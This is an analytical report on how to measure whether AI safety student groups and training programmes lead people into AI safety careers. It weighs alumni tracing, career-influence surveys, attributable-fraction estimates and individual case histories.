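The organisers found no sign that the scores predicted anything. But no cohort had more than 17 participants, and the confidence intervals are so wide that a strong relationship remains possible. Commenters also pointed out that the study covered only applicants who had scored well enough to get in. One compared this to professional basketball, where height is a poor guide to which players are best because they are all tall. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the two spring cohorts.

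The group had begun the analysis after several people who barely got in became extremely engaged. As a result, it decided to admit everyone above a basic standard when it had room, and provisionally advised other groups to do the same. That seems sensible, since interviews take a lot of time and the group had no evidence that interviewing helped. But the study doesn't show whether the scores predicted careers, because a participant who left the group to do full-time research would have ranked below one who stayed to run its events.

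Training programmes also find prediction hard, even though they have more information about their applicants. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) tested how well applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave participants. In three cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 people, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. With so few people, some of that fit is probably due to chance. These people had also all passed a selective admissions process, so the results may understate how well applications would predict ratings across all applicants.

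MATS concluded that it could at best hope to identify applicants who were unlikely to succeed, and that ranking those in the top fifth was largely guesswork. Student groups usually have even less evidence, because many of their applicants have never done any research. A group that gives most of its help to a few early favourites will probably overlook some students who would have done just as well.

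## Tracing former participants through public profiles

Interview scores and course surveys give only weak evidence of later careers, but an organiser can look up former participants after a year or two to see what they went on to do. Many people who work on AI safety have a LinkedIn profile, a page on an employer's website or a published paper, so the organiser can find them even if they never answer an email.

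The organiser starts with everyone who took the course, including people who dropped out, and uses their application forms to note who already worked on AI safety. The organiser then searches for each person by name, decides whether their current job counts as AI safety work, and compares the number of people in the field now with the number at the start.

Suppose 100 people took a course and five of them already worked in the field. Three years later the organiser finds profiles for 80 of the 100 and judges that 20 work on AI safety, an increase of 15. The share working in the field is 20% if the organiser assumes that none of the missing people do, and 25% if the organiser leaves them out. Neither figure is necessarily right, because people without profiles may differ from the rest. People in sensitive government jobs and people who have spent a year out of work may both have good reason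 to stay off LinkedIn.

Even with these gaps, tracing is much better than a list of successes. Organisers are likely to list friends who stayed in touch and forget the person who lost contact after the course and joined a think tank two years later. Searching for everyone on the participant list can find that person, and it keeps those who went into banking in the total. Checking what jobs people had when they joined also stops a group from taking credit for members like the Oxford undergraduate who had already worked for METR.

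### The 2022 alignment course

Two organisers at Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran the course AI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment in 2022. Student groups' own courses are separate but closely related. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, for example, condensed its introductory course from a version by BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that later took over the Cambridge course.

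The Cambridge organisers received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. The organisers estimated from the answers that 18 people already worked in the field. About two years later, they checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for all 342 people, looking for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent alumni a survey in January 2024. The shares below are calculated from the results BlueDot Impact reports.

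| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Working on it roughly full-time about two years later | 123 | 36% |
| Increase | 105 | 31% |
| Part of the increase with no stated interest in such a career at entry | 20 | 6% |
| Part of the increase with tentative plans for such a career at entry | 85 | 25% |

BlueDot reports 37% for the second row, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The figure is a share of the people who received offers, some of whom may not have taken the course. The organisers didn't know who was doing the reading and usually didn't know who came to the sessions, so some of the 123 may have accepted a place and hardly attended.

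The increase of 105 assumes that all 18 people who started in the field were still there. If three had left, 108 people would have entered, which would barely change the result. That result is high by the standards of student groups. The University of British Columbia group's figure was about seven out of roughly 50, or 14%, though less time had passed and its founders didn't report a systematic search.

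### How many entered because of the course

BlueDot credits the course with only some of the 105 careers. It believes that most of the 20 applicants who had planned a different career or had no career plans would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them.

So the course can be credited with bringing in about 6% of the people it accepted, possibly fewer. BlueDot counts all 20 in its conclusion but writes only "most of the 20" in the main text, which could be as few as 11 people, or 3%.

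The split depends heavily on what applicants wrote on a form in January 2022. Even those with no career plans were curious enough about AI alignment to apply for a course on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute a year later. Some of the 20 might well have entered the field during those two years without any course. If half of them had, the course would have brought in only 10 people.

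The rule may be too strict about the other 85. Research on intentions shows that many people never do what they intend, and a tentative plan to enter a small, competitive field must be easy to abandon. Applicants may also have exaggerated their interest to get a place. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without the course, the course brought in another 21 people, and its share doubles to 12%.

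BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 219 people outside the field had also planned to work on AI safety, a number that would help to test the rule. If only a few had, nearly everyone with a plan carried it out, and the 85 probably didn't need much persuading. If 150 had, most people with plans didn't carry them out, and the course could have made the difference for many who did.

The claim about speed is even harder to check, because BlueDot doesn't report the number of survey responses or estimate the time saved. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, it added about 42 years of work. Twenty people who each stayed for ten years would add 200 years. The smaller group could therefore matter more, but only if BlueDot is right about why they entered.

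Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the 2022 course, has doubts about this kind of attribution. People take a course because the topic already interests them, Bernardi writes, so "you'll never know the counterfactual" (quoted in Thomas-Walters, 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*). That is true of what the organisers could learn from these 342 people alone, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. They could have run the same search on the 108 applicants who didn't receive an offer, for comparison.

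Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how much a count of new researchers depends on the criteria used. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project. Its organisers commissioned Arb, whose directors are former participants, to find out how many researchers it had produced. Arb searched for publications by 101 people from three online camps and found 21 who had none before the camp but later published on AI or AI safety, not counting their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight. In a survey, only four people called the camp pivotal, which is under 2% of participants if it made no difference to anyone who didn't reply.

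Arb preferred the middle figure of 8% and gave a range of 5% to 10%. BlueDot's 6% falls within that range but doesn't confirm it, because Arb asked whether people had done research before and BlueDot asked whether they had wanted to work in the field. A search for publications would also miss anyone who went into policy or ran an organisation.

### Newer figures from BlueDot

The 2022 results are out of date. BlueDot describes that year's course as a fixed reading list with a few open-ended discussion prompts. It has since added exercises and started tracking attendance and breaking up poorly attended discussion groups. The applicants have probably changed as well. In January 2022 few people outside the field had heard of AI alignment, so those who applied may have been unusually committed.

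BlueDot gives much less detail for its more recent claims. In a job advert setting out its plans for 2025, BlueDot wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and around 1,000 of them now had "high-impact jobs". That is 20%, but the 5,000 include people who took courses in biosecurity. On its website, BlueDot now claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course.

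Thomas-Walters criticises the 25% claim because BlueDot doesn't define "impactful roles", specify the group that the percentage refers to, or give a method. "Graduates" presumably leaves out people who dropped out. The roles might include short fellowships, whereas the 2022 count was of people working roughly full-time. These figures therefore don't show whether BlueDot's courses lead to more or fewer careers than they did in 2022.

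### Deciding who works on AI safety

The Cambridge organisers looked for work motivated by AI safety, but motives rarely appear on a LinkedIn profile. An employer and a job title, such as "research engineer" at Anthropic, often aren't enough to tell whether AI safety motivated the work.

Sometimes even a person's own description of their job doesn't settle whether it counts as AI safety work. In a survey by MATS, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another worked on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model), and the third was at an incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Organisers might disagree about which of the three, if any, to count as successes.

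Classifying former participants by employer still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which employers count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) includes a count of the organisations in the field, but a reader replied that dozens were missing. The author had never come across the ones the reader named and agreed to add them.

Universities also have trouble classifying their PhD graduates' careers consistently from public profiles. *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (Stayart, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) reports how six careers staff classified the same 572 graduates, using a job title, an employer and a link to a LinkedIn profile or similar page for each. All six agreed on the sector, such as government or academia, for 77% of the graduates, on the broad type of career for 55%, and on the job function for only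 36%.

The team then rewrote its guidance to settle the most troublesome cases. On a new set of 219 records, agreement improved at all three levels, and staff new to the task did nearly as well as the others. Whether someone works on AI safety is more like a question about function than about sector, so two honest organisers could easily get different totals from the same profiles unless they wrote down their rules first. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*, a review of the systems universities use, found that hardly any had been experimentally tested for reliability.

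Two people could independently sort the 169 acceptances from Georgia Tech's 2025–26 courses, and the group could publish how often they agreed. Stayart and colleagues found that staff needed about 100 seconds per record. At that pace, each person would finish in under five hours, once somebody had found the profiles.

People also write their profiles to impress employers. Wang and Jo (2026), in *Career Mobility of Planning Alumni in the United States*, used language models to classify the careers of about 130,000 urban planning graduates from their LinkedIn profiles. The models classed 69.5% as moving upwards, and Wang and Jo suspect self-promotion explains part of this. They also warn that the jobs people list may include volunteering and short projects. A student who lists a three-month SPAR project as a research job could similarly mislead a hurried organiser.

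Wang and Jo started from profiles rather than class lists, so their data omit graduates without a profile. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of over 600 training-programme alumni, has the same gap. Clay judged by eye which alumni worked on AI safety.

Language models make the sorting much faster, but they also make mistakes. In *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), two people read 585 CVs and picked out 153 that showed the skills for technical machine-learning research. One keyword filter found only 46 of these. The language model that found the most, 116, also wrongly accepted 51 other people. Combining three models with three keyword filters correctly identified 79% of the people with these skills and rejected 93% of those without them.

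Those error rates would distort the results most where successes are rare. Suppose 15 of 169 participants really worked in AI safety and an organiser searched for them with an equally accurate tool.

| | Small group | 2022 course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 342 |
| Really in the field | 15 | 123 |
| Found correctly | 12 | 97 |
| Included by mistake | 11 | 16 |
| Total the tool would report | 23 | 113 |

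For the small group, the total would be about 50% too high, and nearly half of the names would be wrong. For the 2022 course, the total would look quite accurate, but only because the number of people missed would nearly equal the number wrongly included. An organiser could remove the wrong names by checking everyone on the tool's list, but would not find the three real successes that the tool had missed, because they would not be on it.

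That test used models from 2025 and gave them only CVs. A current AI agent can search the web and compare several pages about the same person, so it would probably do better.

### Kairos's count of about 80 people

Kairos used such an agent in 2026 to find the roughly 80 people in its count. The agent went through the records of past programmes and searched for participants who now worked full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked its list by hand.

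This kind of check removes mistakes from the list but doesn't add anyone the agent missed, so the number probably understates how many people are in jobs, though not necessarily how many needed Kairos to get them.

The 80 people come from several programmes with very different participants, from the organisers in Pathfinder to people in SPAR who may never have belonged to a student group. Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops for people considering a career in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 came through each programme.

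The search probably missed ordinary members of student groups. Kairos traced people from its own records, and a student who attends a weekly discussion at Georgia Tech or MIT would appear there only after, for example, going on to SPAR or becoming an organiser with Pathfinder support. The count is therefore better evidence about organisers and programme participants than about the much larger number of students who take an introductory course.

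Kairos also does not give a conversion rate. The over 600 people it had trained by autumn 2025 are a poor denominator, because the 80 may include people who joined later. Calculating a useful rate would require counting the participants in each round of each programme and following them all for the same length of time.

Kairos nevertheless says it was the main route into AI safety for "a very large fraction" of the 80, and gives three reasons. It works with people near the start of their careers, many of the 80 had not taken part in any other organisation's AI safety programme, and surveys from before and after its programmes suggest that the programmes make a difference.

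The second reason is the most persuasive, because someone whose only contact with the field was a SPAR project had fewer other ways into it. But Kairos says "many" without giving a number, and a Pathfinder organiser always belongs to a student group, which could claim credit for the same career. Working with beginners is weaker evidence, because SPAR is so selective that the people it accepts might have done well elsewhere. The surveys could be valuable, but Kairos reports neither their results nor how many people answered.

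Kairos described the exercise as a "shallow retrospective" and published it while announcing $50 million in new funding and advertising for staff. Searching public profiles was a sensible way to find successful participants quickly. Showing what Kairos had contributed would also have required a comparison with similar people who hadn't taken part, and Thomas-Walters found no published comparison group for Kairos or any of the other 16 programmes in the audit.

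Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is building, may provide better data than public profiles. Programmes and employers can use it to share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Several organisations in the United States are already trying it, and Kairos hopes it will also help programmes track their results. An organiser could then see when a person joined each programme without reconstructing the dates from LinkedIn. People who opt out would still be missing, and they may differ systematically from those who take part.

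### How long it takes to reach useful work

The result of a search depends on how long the organiser waits before searching, and estimates of the right interval vary widely. When Kairos started in mid-2024, it thought its best participants would need one to three years to begin useful work. It now estimates 5 to 9 months for its most promising participants. Kairos thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency. More of them are leaving university early to work on AI safety, or giving up well-paid jobs to retrain.

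The organiser at the University of Chicago, by contrast, expected beginners to need three years or more. Both estimates can be right, because Kairos's covers only its strongest participants, while the Chicago organiser was thinking of bright first-year students with no research experience. According to the same comment on the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's retrospective, such students have a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR.

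The two also have different endpoints. The Chicago organiser meant a place at a good research organisation. Kairos doesn't define its endpoint, "time-to-impact", which could include a useful project or political work before any permanent job.

A first-year student who intends to finish a degree will usually not take a full-time job for about three years or more, however talented they are. The same student might need only nine months if they drop out. The Chicago organiser knew of three students there who had dropped out, and thought that those most determined to have an effect soon generally dropped out.

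Kairos's estimate may be too low even for its best participants. Kairos had existed for little more than two years when it published the figure, so it couldn't have seen anyone take three years. Suppose ten people finish a programme at the same time, two find good jobs within eight months and the other eight need three years. After one year, only the first two have a time that can be measured. Kairos says it looked at people it had identified as promising, not just those who had already found work. But moving into the field quickly probably makes someone look more promising, which would also make the estimate too low.

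BlueDot's 2022 course provides a rough check from before the recent rush. Of the 324 people who weren't in the field when the organisers accepted them, about a third were working in it roughly two years later. Some of them must have entered the field faster than the Chicago estimate for beginners, but BlueDot doesn't report how many were students or when each person started work.

A student group that searched for its members nine months after a course would find mostly graduate students, people who already had research experience, and the few who had left university. It would have to search again after its first-year students graduated to learn what they went on to do.

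## What people already in the field say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people who worked on reducing catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. This approach started with people's careers and looked back, unlike tracing what former course participants went on to do. University groups rated well as an influence both times. However, most of these were effective altruism groups, and the surveys covered mainly people who had already succeeded.

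### The 2023 survey

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the results of the 2023 survey. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds student groups, training programmes and other ways of bringing people into the field, so the results are partly about whether the team's own grants work. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked each of them to name the four most important influences on their career and gave them no list to choose from, so they could name personal influences such as a partner.

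| Influence | People who named it | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early voice on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (not defined) | 22 | 7% |
| The writing of Will MacAskill, a philosopher of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
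| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online version | 5 | 2% |

University groups came first partly because Bergal's team combined many separate groups into one category, whereas 80,000 Hours is a single organisation. University groups also led by only 16 people, so a different 329 respondents might easily have put 80,000 Hours first. Everyone could name four influences, so a person who named a university group may have thought three other things mattered just as much.

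Bergal warns that the sample may not be representative. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for the field. Someone who joined a student group and then a training programme is more likely to be on such an organisation's contact list than an engineer who read some papers and applied to a lab. The share for the whole field is therefore probably below 25%.

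Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought to mind the programmes that Open Philanthropy funds. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among career influences when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. The 2023 figures come from open-ended questions, so this bias should affect them less. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the published percentages are not adjusted.

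The survey is also old for such a young field. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and Harvard's AI safety group started only in the spring of 2022. Most of the 82 people must therefore have meant effective altruism groups, although the published table doesn't separate the two kinds. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. The six mentions of MATS also reflect the survey's age, because MATS was still new in 2022.

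Very few respondents named an introductory course. Only five put the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals among their top four influences. BlueDot Impact later traced 123 people from its 2022 course into the field, but the 2022 participants had little time to establish themselves by 2023, and few of them may have received the survey. Still, the low number fits BlueDot's view that most of its successful participants already wanted to work in the field when they applied.

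### The 2020 survey and its impact points

Open Philanthropy's earlier survey covers fewer people in much more detail. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran it, invited 242 people whose careers they or their advisers expected to do a great deal of good. They looked for people who had come to their attention, or risen in their estimation, since mid-2017. They offered $200 for a completed form, which Rose thinks took about three hours, and 217 people replied. Because most people replied, the main bias comes from whom they invited.

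Some respondents to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) worked outside AI, in other areas of policy, in research on which global problems matter most, or in building up the effective altruism movement. A large group had no settled plans. Most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, before nearly all of today's AI safety groups existed.

The survey measured influence in several ways, including a score that Open Philanthropy called "impact points". Respondents rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places, one of which was "Local EA groups, including student groups". Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point for each respondent who said it had slightly helped them have a positive impact on the world, 3 points for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot". It subtracted the same numbers if the influence had hindered them. Nobody could use the highest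 rating more than three times. An influence's score was its total as a percentage of all the points awarded.

On this scale, a group that helped one person a lot scores the same as a group that helped ten people a little. The choice of 1, 3 and 10 is a judgement, and different numbers would give different results.

A second version also weighted each respondent by how much good Open Philanthropy's advisers guessed that person's career would do. If the one person helped a lot had a weight of 80 and the ten people helped slightly had a weight of 20 each, the one person would contribute 800 weighted points and the ten would contribute 200 in total.

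For individual groups, Open Philanthropy also read respondents' written answers and occasionally adjusted a rating that didn't match them. Respondents mentioned 66 university and city groups. The table shows how Open Philanthropy divided the points among these groups.

| Groups | Share of points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
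| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These figures are shares of the credit given to groups, which was only a small part of all the credit given. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose puts the combined share of meeting groups and online forums at 10–20% of the total for the 34 influences, depending on the measure. University groups therefore received at most about 15%. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours together received 60–70%.

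University groups do better in the weighted column because the people Open Philanthropy rated most highly gave them more of the credit. But people who had worked in the field longer also tended to get higher weights, since they'd had more time to do something impressive. They would have come through the groups that existed when they were students, and the four leading universities had some of the oldest groups.

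Those universities may also attract people who are likely to enter the field anyway. Sixty-one percent of respondents had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities. Rose mentions MIT as a university where a group could perhaps have achieved much more. Even so, 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, each of which has nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely as one at Oxford or Cambridge to end up in the survey, so a strong group evidently wasn't the only way into the field.

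A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said running it was what mattered. A student who spends two years organising events gets far more from a group than one who attends for eight weeks. Georgia Tech's group has a ten-member executive board and a course that enrols more than 70 students each semester, so few members can have the experience of running it. The points therefore reflect what groups did for their organisers more than what they did for ordinary members.

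Local groups also ranked higher when respondents had to think of influences themselves than when they worked from the list. They came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the former kind of question, but fourth or seventh on the latter. Rose looked closely at 50 people's answers and found that about a fifth had chosen something from the list over an influence they had earlier put among their most important. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, or lead them to name an organisation because they like it. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which explanation was right and recommended giving its measures roughly equal weight.

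### From surveys of successes to the effect of groups

Neither survey can show how likely a member is to enter the field, because both left out nearly all the members who didn't. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data are mainly about success stories. The 2023 results would be the same whether 1,000 or 20,000 students had passed through the groups that the 82 people named, but those 82 would be 8% of the students in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

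Surveys like these can, however, help to answer a different question: what share of the people in the field would not have entered it without a group? Epidemiologists ask the same question about diseases when they estimate how many cases of lung cancer would not have happened without smoking. They call the answer the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = p × (1 − 1/RR)

Here p is the share of people in the field who had been in a group. RR, the relative risk, is the factor by which group membership multiplies a person's chance of entering the field.

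Suppose 20 of 1,000 group members enter the field, and membership doubled their chances, so RR is 2. Ten would have entered anyway, and the other ten, or half, entered because of the group. The part of the formula in brackets gives this half. Multiplying it by p converts it from a share of the members who entered to a share of everyone who entered.

In the 2020 survey, 155 of the 217 respondents had some contact with a local group, so p is 0.71. That is too high for university groups, because it includes city groups and people who had very little contact with any group. In the 2023 survey, p is at least 0.25, because the 25% of respondents who named a university group must have had contact with one. The table shows the result for both values of p.

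| RR | Members who entered because of the group | Attributable fraction if p is 0.71 | Attributable fraction if p is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| 5 | 80% | 57% | 20% |

Nobody knows the value of RR. If it is 1, all 155 people would have entered the field anyway, while if it is 5, about 124 of them would not have entered without the groups. Neither survey rules out either value. The fraction cannot exceed p, so groups could account for at most 71% of the 2020 respondents, however large their effect.

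The RR in the formula compares how members fared with how the same people would have fared without a group. Comparing members with other students at the same university would overestimate it because of the selection effect. The RR probably also varies a great deal between members. Someone who went to one talk and someone who ran the group for two years both count among the 155, but the talk is unlikely to have had as large an effect.

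The calculation also leaves out speed-ups, since it counts only people who would never have entered the field without a group.

### What a group can do for a member

Individual histories show how a group might change someone's career, though they can't supply the missing number. Bergal published the histories of nine people and asked each of them what had mattered most. Bergal chose people who seemed to be doing valuable work and admits that the selection is to some extent cherry-picked. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote eight of the nine summaries. Six of the nine people had belonged to a student group, and four of those had helped to run one.

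An AI safety group helped Adam Kaufman at several points. He had long thought that an AI far more intelligent than people would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build one in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading group, made most of his close friends there and became convinced that the problem was urgent. At one of the group's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood and took time off from his degree to stay on. He still works there.

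Kaufman says the group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. He also thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without the conversation with Shlegeris, and that he needed the internship to get the job. These claims can all be true, but if he needed the group, the conversation and MATS, then the Harvard group and MATS could each count his whole career as their effect. Adding up such claims from different organisations would count the same careers more than once.

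#### Information

A group can help simply by showing students that the field exists. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive during his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he did not know anyone was working on this until he met people at Harvard who were. One of them, Stephen Casper, taught him practical machine learning. Nadeau now helps choose which technical AI safety research Coefficient Giving funds, and he calls that first connection "really counterfactual".

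Groups can pass on this kind of information with very little effort. Open Philanthropy reports that among respondents in 2020 who first heard of effective altruism or related ideas through a group, the largest number had attended an event. Others had read a mailing list, visited a fair for student societies or seen the group listed on the university's website. Half of all respondents who gave an age had first heard of the ideas by age 20, so university was a natural place to encounter them.

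Student groups are probably less important now as a source of information. A student in 2018 could easily study computer science for four years without hearing that anyone worked on AI safety. Since then, AI has become a topic in daily news and election campaigns, and newcomers can find reading lists and courses online. Even before this change, Catherine Brewer didn't need a group to learn about the field, because she had found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before starting university.

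#### Friendship

Brewer joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, helped run its programmes and made friends there who cared about AI safety. Brewer became interested in the subject through arguments with them. After two fellowships, Brewer joined Open Philanthropy and now helps award its grants on AI governance.

Brewer estimates having taken AI safety seriously about six months sooner because these people were around. If so, the group mainly sped Brewer up, and Brewer would add nothing to the attributable fraction. But those six months led to the first summer fellowship. If Brewer had missed that summer's applications, the delay could have been a year, or Brewer might have taken a different job in the meantime. In retrospect, it is hard to tell whether someone would have entered the field slightly later without the group or not at all.

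Friends can make an unusual career seem possible in a way that reading doesn't. Bergal speculates that events often lead people who have followed the subject online, rather abstractly, to seriously consider changing careers, especially when they meet others in person who are at a similar stage. Kaufman thinks he probably needed a community of intelligent people planning such careers before he would seriously consider one himself.

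The surveys may understate groups' role in these friendships. On one measure from 2020, conversations and other direct contact with particular people received 30% of the credit, compared with about 10% for groups and online forums together. A respondent who met an important friend through a student group might well have named the friend and left out the group. It is unclear how often this happened, since many of the people named would have been colleagues or advisers.

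Friendship can also make it harder to turn down AI safety work. A reader commenting on Bergal's article describes meeting dozens of people with experience in other worthwhile work who seemed to feel pressured to move into AI regardless of their skills or interests. A student whose close friends all plan to work on AI safety may feel the same pressure. If that student takes a safety job and does it badly, a survey would still record the group as a strong influence.

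#### Encouragement to apply

Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before its AI safety group formally existed and joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss threats to humanity's survival. He attended a long workshop in California and then a bootcamp on how neural networks work internally, which led to an internship at Redwood Research. He later directed the Harvard group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. People in the field disagree about whether safety researchers should join companies like OpenAI.

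Wu gives much of the credit to members of the group who noticed him early and "made sure to bump me to apply to things". He thinks this made him much more likely to attend the bootcamp. Brewer's first fellowship also began with a suggestion from someone in the Oxford group. Students who doubt they are good enough may never start an application, even though applying takes only a few hours.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how neural networks work internally, had plenty of information and friends but still needed encouragement to pursue AI safety. He had read about AI risk since he was a teenager and spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but expected to go into finance. In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him to stop waiting until he was certain and put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought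 to contact. After graduating, he nearly accepted a job at a trading firm but chose a year of AI safety internships instead.

Nanda's group contributed friendships, but the decisive encouragement came from another organisation. A group that is good at starting conversations may therefore achieve little unless someone also tells members what to apply for. A group can also influence people who aren't members. Aric Floyd never had time for Stanford's effective altruism group, but its leaders asked him to help with similar work at MIT, and he went on to present videos about AI. Comparing members with non-members would wrongly count him among the people the group didn't influence.

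#### Introductions to employers

Retreats can introduce students to people who hire researchers. Kaufman and Nadeau both met their future employers this way. At a small workshop in 2022, Nadeau talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau stayed in California for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected, and the job led to an internship. The workshop invitation, which he calls "extremely random", came from people outside any one student group.

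Student groups now arrange such meetings. Speakers at the Harvard and MIT groups' retreat in April 2025 included a Redwood researcher and professors from two other universities, and CAIAC mentions meeting students from Boston University and Georgia Tech there. AISST says that both existing members and people taking the introductory course can attend these joint workshops.

Groups far from the main employers, such as the one at the University of British Columbia, can't introduce members to employers as easily. Georgia Tech's group has partly overcome this problem by finding speakers through former members, professors and unsolicited emails. Its first successful alumni may therefore help later members meet employers, an effect that would be hard to detect in a survey of either the alumni or the later members.

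#### The Georgia Tech cases

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative attributes three of its main successes to one-to-one conversations. A dinner brought in Parv, now chief of staff at METR. Glenn Matlin met Parv and another organiser, Yixiong, to discuss his research, and they stayed in touch. Matlin has since continued his MATS research in an extension of the programme and is starting an organisation to study which training data give language models particular personas. Andrew came to the group through his friendship with Yixiong and a conversation with another organiser over pizza. The organisers don't say what he went on to do.

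Through these conversations, Parv got a role in the group that he could start immediately, while Matlin, already a researcher, got sustained discussion of his existing work. The organisers do not describe either case as persuading someone who had no interest in AI.

The group's leaders would hold around 120 conversations over 30 weeks of term, at about four a week. If the three successes came from one year's conversations, they would be 2 or 3% of the total. That could still be an excellent use of time, because 120 half-hour conversations take 60 hours and a career lasts decades. But Parv and Matlin were evidently capable people who might have found another way into the field.

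#### Running the group

For some students, organising a group is their first experience of working in the field. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, helped to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD. He ranks the group first among the influences on his career because it introduced him to AI safety and taught him to manage projects. He later joined the staff of MATS after sending one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, which was similar to the work he had done for the group.

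Other people became prominent in the field without a student group. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, does not mention one. Someone handed him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he then spent years studying machine learning to prepare for safety work. He credits people who already cared about the subject, a personal grant that made the change financially safe, and MATS, without which he says Apollo would not exist. His case shows that RR compares a group with whatever else a student might have come across, such as a book, a friend or a training programme.

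### Students who left or paused university

Four of Bergal's nine people interrupted their studies for AI safety. Kaufman took time off to work at Redwood. Nadeau took a semester off for his internship at Redwood and later graduated. Hobbhahn paused his PhD before joining MATS. Rachel Weinberg, who had started an effective altruism group at her university, took a semester off to study AI safety and found that research didn't interest her.

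Student groups have produced similar cases more recently. An earlier OAISI committee list shows Nick Marsh, a co-founder of the Oxford group, on leave from the third year of his computer science and philosophy degree to work with the AI Futures Project. The three students the University of Chicago organiser knew of who had dropped out took a bigger step, because a student on leave can usually return.

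A pause can be valuable even when it doesn't lead to a research career. Weinberg learned within one semester that research was not for her, which is better than finding out in the third year of a PhD. She worked as a web developer and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people with opposing views about AI. She has remained in the field, but a count of researchers would not include her.

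The groups rarely appear to be the direct cause of these decisions. Kaufman left after MATS had given him a place at Redwood, and Nadeau left for an internship he already had. Their groups helped them reach people who could offer such opportunities. Leaving university with a position already arranged is much safer than dropping out and then looking for work.

Many people in the field believe time is short. In a reply to readers, Bergal says that many people, including some still at university, begin useful work within a year of becoming involved. One reader argued that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the following year will never catch up with AI systems at research. A student who believed this would have a strong reason not to wait for a degree, or a reason to avoid research altogether. Another reader replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and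 that helping people understand AI and its dangers matters more.

The histories can't show how leaving university usually turns out. Bergal picked people whose careers had gone well, so someone who left, failed to find a job and returned a year later was unlikely to be included. Open Philanthropy's larger surveys would probably have missed that person too.

Students who leave early can also make a group look more effective than it is. Suppose two groups each have ten members who will become safety researchers. In one group, five of them take leave to start work immediately, while everyone in the other finishes a three-year degree first. After a year, an organiser would count five safety researchers from the first group and none from the second, though both could have ten after four years.

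## What the records of training programmes show

Training programmes keep fuller records than student groups do. They know who applied and whom they accepted, and many survey their alumni about jobs. If they also asked applicants about membership in student AI safety groups, they could count how many of their participants had been members. MATS, SPAR, ERA, GovAI and Horizon don't appear to publish such a count.

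### How participants reached the programmes

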